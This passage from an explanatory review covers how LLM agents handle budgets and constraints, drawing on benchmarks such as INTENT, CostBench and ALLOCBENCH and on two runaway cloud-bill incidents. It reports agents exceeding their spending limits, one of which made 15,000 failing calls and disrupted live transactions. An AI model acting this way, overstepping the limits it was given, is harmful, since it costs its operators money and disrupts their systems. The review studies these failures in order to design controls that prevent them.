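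| Model writing the plans | Accepted all the user's constraints | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 90% |

Qwen3-4B usually had the right constraints but rarely wrote a plan that passed every check. A solver might close much of this gap by taking the constraints from TRACE and searching for a plan itself, but Li and colleagues did not test this. Their TravelPlanner experiment was also easier than discovering a new constraint, because the possible constraints were the requirements the user had stated.

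### Early and late checks compared

The best-known comparison of early and late checking is between HiMAP-Travel and ATLAS. HiMAP-Travel's final pass rate is 17.65 points higher on TravelPlanner's test requests, but the systems differ in much more than the timing of their checks.

| | HiMAP-Travel | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Training on TravelPlanner | 45 requests | None |
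| Planning | Several days at once | Whole trip |
| Restaurant and transport rules | Built into the ledger | Not supplied |
| Validation pass rate | 52.8% | 44.4% |
| Validation pass rate with both rules supplied | 52.8% | 59.4% |
| Test pass rate | 52.7% | 35.0% |

When ATLAS is given the two rules that HiMAP-Travel's ledger enforces, it has the higher validation pass rate. HiMAP-Travel's lead when ATLAS lacks those rules is therefore weak evidence for early checking. ATLAS also uses a more capable model, so its higher pass rate doesn't show that late checking is better.

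Bui and colleagues also compared HiMAP-Travel with DeepTravel, which plans the days in sequence, using the same model, training method and tools for both. HiMAP-Travel passed 52.7% of the test requests and DeepTravel 44.0%. This is a fairer comparison, but HiMAP-Travel still differs by having a coordinator, separate day planners and a ledger. Its advantage was about 11 points on easy and medium requests but only 3.4 on hard ones, where early detection should help most if dead ends are the main problem. The result for hard requests is uncertain because DeepTravel's pass rate on them had a standard deviation of 12.3 points across training runs.

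Bui and colleagues' test of HiMAP-Travel without its early-report reward comes closest to changing only the timing of checks. The reward cut planning time by a third but raised the final pass rate by less than three points. Removing it also changed the planners' training, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

Systems can also combine the two approaches. *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (2025) divides a task among several agents and checks constraints both while the agents plan and when it merges their results. An agent that only drafts an itinerary can leave all its checks until the end, but one that makes non-refundable purchases needs at least some checks before it pays.

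## Budgets on the agent's own tool calls

An agent can't get its money back for a paid tool call, such as a search of a financial database, even if the call returns nothing useful, so any check has to come before the call.

The cost of the rest of the run is also harder to estimate. A flight listed at $260 costs $260, but a $10 search that fails half the time costs $20 on average if the agent repeats it until it works. An estimate of the minimum remaining cost can be far too low if it assumes that every call succeeds the first time.

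### Agents that know their prices

In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) added prices to StableToolBench, a version of ToolBench with reproducible tool responses. They used 765 tasks, such as collecting a company's financial figures. For each task, they retrieved 20 relevant tools and gave each a random price between 5 and 50 credits per call. The budget for each task was 50 credits, so two calls at the average price would exceed it.

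A language model judged whether the agent had solved each task. A run that went over budget counted as a failure, however good its answer was.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini, within budget | GPT-4.1 mini, solved | GPT-5 nano, within budget | GPT-5 nano, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
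| DFSDT, with blocking | 100% | 44.9% | 100% | 57.2% |
| BTP, with blocking | 100% | 46.4% | 100% | 57.7% |
| BATS, with blocking | 100% | 53.0% | 100% | 52.8% |
| Single simulation before each call | 100% | 58.9% | 100% | 71.4% |
| INTENT | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

Telling the agents about prices helped a lot, but GPT-4.1 mini still went over budget on 32.8% of tasks. In one run, the task was to fetch Google's cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios. The agent noted that it had to be careful with its 50 credits, then spent 38 on the cash flow data. The tool result ended with a reminder that 12 credits remained. The agent wrote that it would use them for the balance sheet, then called a tool that cost 23. It finished 11 credits over budget, without the current ratio the user had asked for.

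This agent had the limit, the price and its balance in the prompt, so it didn't lack information. It failed to compare two numbers.

### Staying within budget and solving the task

Liu and colleagues adapted three of the methods in the table from older ones, adding software that blocks any call that would exceed the remaining budget. DFSDT explores different sequences of calls and abandons a sequence when the next call would go over budget. BTP uses past results to give each tool a quota of calls. BATS tracks the remaining budget and adjusts the agent's behaviour to it.

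Blocking guarantees that the agent stays within budget, so the 100% figures aren't evidence of good planning. With blocking alone, the agents still failed on 42% to 55% of tasks. Many of those failures were avoidable, because an exhaustive search found a solution within budget for about 82% of the tasks. An agent that spends 38 credits on its first call and is then refused a 23-credit call has stayed within budget, but it can no longer finish the task or undo the first call.

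All three blocking methods nevertheless solved more tasks than the prompt did. This is partly because the scoring already counts an over-budget run as a failure, so blocking the call that would break the limit can't make the result worse. Blocking could still harm a user who would prefer a complete answer for 61 credits to an incomplete one for 38. Liu and colleagues don't report how many over-budget runs ended with a good answer, so the size of this loss is unknown.

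### Predicting the cost of a plan

INTENT, the method Liu and colleagues propose, adds a lookahead check. When the agent proposes a call, the software holds it back and simulates the rest of the run. A small language model generates plausible tool results, and the agent responds to them as if they were real. Every simulated call succeeds, so the simulation shows the sequence of calls the agent plans to make.

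A second small model then estimates the probability ρ that each call will satisfy the agent's intention, meaning that it returns what the agent said it was looking for. If the agent repeats a call until it works, and each try succeeds with probability ρ, it needs 1/ρ tries on average. A call with price c therefore has an expected cost of c/ρ. With B as the remaining budget, the software allows the proposed call if the agent can afford it now and

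γ × (c₁/ρ₁ + c₂/ρ₂ + … + cₙ/ρₙ) ≤ B,

where the sum covers the proposed call and all the simulated ones. Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.5. The retry assumption is pessimistic, since a real agent may switch to another tool after a failure, and γ compensates for this.

In the Google task, the agent again first proposed the 38-credit cash flow tool, and then an 11-credit income statement. This plan costs 49 credits at list prices, which fits the budget. But the predicted chance of success was 35% for the first call and 97% for the second, so the expected costs were about 109 and 11 credits. Half of their sum is about 60, so the software rejected the call. It showed the agent the planned calls with their prices and success probabilities.

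The agent then proposed a 7-credit tool with a 2% chance of success, which the software also rejected. It next chose a 9-credit tool, which the software accepted. The agent then bought the income statement for 11 credits and the balance sheet for 23, bringing the total to 43.

The prediction may have been too pessimistic about the 38-credit tool, which had worked on the first try in the run without INTENT. Rejecting the tool was still useful, because calling it would have left the agent with too few credits to get the balance sheet.

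With γ at 0.5, the lookahead check can approve a plan with an expected cost of twice the remaining budget. The software also lets a rejected call through if the agent immediately proposes it again and the remaining budget covers it. The guarantee against overspending comes entirely from the simpler test that the budget covers the next call. The lookahead check is meant to help the agent solve the task.

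### What looking ahead adds

The version with a single simulation is closest to a plain lookahead check. It simulates one possible continuation, including failed calls, and rejects the proposed call if the total exceeds the remaining budget. It solved 6 percentage points more tasks than the best blocking method with GPT-4.1 mini, and 14 points more with GPT-5 nano. The methods also differ in other ways, but this is some of the better evidence that checking the budget before a call can increase success as well as limit spending.

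Liu and colleagues also tested INTENT with parts removed or replaced, using GPT-4.1 mini as the model. The share of solved tasks fell from 63.8% to 60.2% when INTENT evaluated only the next call, without simulating later ones. It fell to 59.3% when INTENT treated every call as certain to succeed, and to 62.7% when each tool's past success rate replaced the predicted probabilities. One percentage point is about eight tasks, so the smallest of these differences could be chance. A developer could probably get most of the benefit from a simple record of how often each tool works.

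INTENT spent less on tools than the agent with prices in its prompt (with GPT-4.1 mini, 24.9 credits per task compared with 43.4), but it used about three times as many tokens. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the tools are expensive compared with the model. Stopping a hopeless run early, by contrast, saves computation but doesn't make more runs succeed.

The random prices probably make the task easier than a real market would. An expensive tool was no more likely to be good than a cheap one, so an agent that switched to a cheaper tool often lost no quality. Both models are also small and fairly old, and stronger ones may overspend less.

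### Budgeting in a game and in a coding task

The agent in the Google task mentioned its budget and then ignored it. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether models lack the ability to ration a budget or have it but don't apply it. The limited resource is the number of reusable scripts an agent may write, not money.

In the simplest version, the model sees 60 balls in eight colours, one at a time, and can keep up to three colours. Keeping a colour earns a point for the current ball and for every later ball of that colour. Three common colours make up about 85% of the balls, but the model isn't told this. Keeping the first three colours it sees may waste a choice on a rare one, while waiting for a colour to reappear loses only a point each time.

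The other versions use the same sequences but replace the colours with eight types of maths problem. In the full version, the agent can write up to three scripts, and each script can solve all later problems of its type. The table gives the share of choices for which the model waited until a colour or type repeated.

| Version | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
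| Coloured balls | 72% | 96% | 85% | 76% |
| Maths problems, claimed with a tool call | 67% | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| Maths problems, claim must include code | 1% | 8% | 15% | 61% |
| Maths problems, script must work | 0% | 1% | 12% | 0% |

All four models waited more than 70% of the time in the ball game but at most 12% of the time when they had to write working scripts. They still waited when they claimed a problem type with a simple tool call, so the change came from having to write code, not from tool use itself. In the ball game, Opus wrote that it was too early to commit. In the full version, it said on the first problem that it would write a script and mentioned the budget only when one script was left.

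The models therefore have some ability to ration a budget but don't apply it while working on a concrete task. Wang and Xu suspect this comes from training on coding problems unrelated to each other, where a script has no value after the current problem, but they did not test this. They ran both GPT models without reasoning, and more reasoning might have helped.

Training on the abstract game did not fix the problem. After Wang and Xu trained an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, to play the game, the model waited on 94% of choices, up from 26%. The change carried over to coins in a treasure chest and arrows in a quiver, but not to maths problems, even when the model didn't have to write code.

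It is less clear that the models were wrong to write scripts immediately. On these sequences, waiting for one repeat earns an average of 43.0 points, while choosing at first sight earns 34.6. But Wang and Xu designed the sequences to penalize early choices by including a rare type among the first three problems. For an agent that considers all mixtures of the eight types equally likely, their simulations give 37.0 points for waiting and 36.7 for not waiting. The stronger evidence is that the same model, with the same information, behaved so differently in the two settings.

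Wang and Xu suggest that one agent could decide when a script is worth writing and another could write it. They haven't tested this, but in experiments by Cheng, Cai and colleagues, a planning model paired with an executing model recognised missing tools more often than a single model did. A spending check outside the model would work the same way whatever the task.

### Finding the cheapest tools when prices change

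An agent can also waste money without breaking any limit. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents find the cheapest way to complete a travel task without a spending cap. Each task has a fixed sequence of steps, such as identifying the user's preferences, searching for options and filtering them. Each step has its own tool, with a random cost between 15 and 25. Combined tools carry out several consecutive steps at once and cost slightly more or less than the separate tools would in total.

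When the task has five steps, there are 15 ways to complete it without repeating a step or using a single tool for everything, and with eight steps there are 127. An agent can find the cheapest by adding up the cost of each.

GPT-5 chose the cheapest sequence of tool calls in 95.5% of five-step tasks but less than 75% of eight-step tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 83.7% of the five-step tasks, and the other eight models did so in less than 60%. GPT-4o, at 13.7%, was barely better than a simple rule that picks the tool with the lowest average cost at each step (10.8%). The best-performing models also listed more of the possible sequences before choosing.

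Repeated and unnecessary calls often add more to an agent's total cost than calling tools in a poor sequence. GPT-4o's average excess cost was 1.18, more than four times that of the simple rule. When Liu and colleagues excluded runs with redundant calls, it fell to 0.23. Software can block an exact repeat of a successful call without knowing the best plan.

Price changes during a run caused much larger problems. A single unannounced change lowered the rate at which GPT-5 found the exact cheapest sequence by about 20 percentage points, and Gemini's rate by almost 40. In the hardest setting with price changes, GPT-5 chose the cheapest sequence only 34.9% of the time. Banning a tool altered the best sequence more than a price change did, but it reduced the models' performance less. The environment announced bans, whereas the agent had to notice price changes itself. So part of the difficulty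 seems to be noticing that the old plan is out of date.

A lookahead check has the same weakness if it uses old prices. The software should look up the current price before each call and recalculate the cost of the remaining steps whenever a price has changed.

### Adjusting effort to the remaining budget

An agent with a fixed limit on tool calls still has to decide how to divide them between trying new ideas and finishing the most promising one. In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) present a search method that bases this decision on how much of the budget is left. The agent answers questions that require several Wikipedia searches, within limits on tool calls and on the tokens the model writes.

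The method keeps a tree of partial attempts. After each step, the same language model scores how much new information the step provided, and the software adds this to the attempt's value V. To decide which attempt to continue, the software calculates the fraction of tool calls and the fraction of tokens remaining. It takes the smaller of the two, r, and chooses each attempt with a probability proportional to

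V^(1/r).

If one attempt has a value of 0.8 and another 0.4, the software continues the better one about 67% of the time when the full budget is left (r = 1), 80% when half is left, and 94% when a quarter is left. The agent therefore explores more at first and concentrates on its best attempt as the budget runs out.

Li and colleagues compared this with running separate attempts until the budget ran out and taking the most common answer. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on four sets of questions.

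| Model and method | 5 tool calls | 20 tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, separate attempts | 19.4% | 33.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, budget-aware search | 33.8% | not stated |
| Qwen3-30B, separate attempts | 28.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, budget-aware search | 38.6% | not stated |

With five calls, the search did at least about as well as separate attempts with 20. The budget rule accounts for a good part of this. In a test with GPT-OSS-20B and ten calls, separate attempts got 26.8% of answers right, and a tree search that chose attempts at random got 21.5%. Adding the scores raised the tree search's accuracy to 30.9%, and adding the budget rule as well raised it to 38.8%. Almost half of the gain from the budget rule came from one of the four question sets.

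If the agent uses its last tool call before it has an answer, the method's software picks the most promising partial attempt and prompts the model to answer from what it has found. The software does the same when few tokens remain, so that some are left for writing the answer. An incomplete search can therefore still produce a result.

The savings might be smaller on a real bill. Only successful tool calls count against the limit, while many paid services charge for failed ones too. The token limit covers output tokens but not input tokens, and a tree search may have to process a lot of text again.

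### Two runaway bills

Real agents have run up large bills because nothing limited their calls. One case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (Mandiant, 2026), a report from Google Cloud's security business. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered it in the trade press, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details.

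The report describes an agent that reconciled anomalies in the accounts of an unnamed global financial-services company. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. Nobody had attacked the system, but the agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour. This ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

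The agent was repeating a call that didn't work, not choosing between a cheap plan and an expensive one. Each call cost only about $3, which would look harmless by itself. INTENT's formula fits this case well, because the expected cost c/ρ grows without limit as the chance of success ρ approaches zero. But the software would need an accurate estimate of ρ, and one based on normal records might be too high. A simple limit on consecutive failures would have caught the problem after a few dollars.

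In the other case, a hobbyist's agent rented five large Amazon cloud servers in May 2026 to scan a volunteer-run network (Cross, 2026, *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*). A small server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The agent had no spending limit and needed no approval, and the bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours. The operator asked the community for donations, and Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

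### Alerts, stops and reservations

Developers can apply a spending limit in several ways. An alert sends a message to a person while the agent keeps working. A stop halts the agent after a charge has taken the total over the limit. A check before each call refuses any call that would take the total over the limit. The table applies these to the accounting agent with a limit of $500, assuming that it made one call at a time and spent its $50,000 evenly over an hour.

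| Control | Total spending |
|---|---|
| Alert, and a person halts the agent ten minutes later | About $8,800 |
| Stop after the limit is crossed | About $503 |
| Check before each call | At most $500 |

Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, argues that a billing dashboard or an alert is therefore not a real control. In this example, a stop works almost as well as checking each call beforehand, because each call is cheap. The difference is larger when calls are expensive. In the Google task, a stop would have let the agent spend 61 credits on a budget of 50, because it would have acted only after the 23-credit call. A stop also depends on up-to-date figures. If the provider reported charges an hour late, the whole $50,000 would be gone before the software reacted.

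Even a check before each call can fail if the agent makes several calls at once, because two calls could each pass against the same balance and together exceed the limit. HiMAP-Travel's ledger solves this problem with a lock. Another solution is a reservation, which adds the price of each call to the total before the call begins so that the next check counts it.

If a call's exact price isn't known beforehand, the software can reserve the maximum possible cost and release the unused part afterwards. This keeps spending within the limit but can block calls the agent could have afforded. For example, an agent with $10 left couldn't make a call that might cost $12, even if such calls usually cost $4.

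A rented server needs a different kind of reservation because it keeps costing money after the call that started it. The software could reserve the price of a fixed number of hours and shut the server down when they run out. Checking only the first hour's price would have greatly underestimated the cost of each of the hobbyist's servers.
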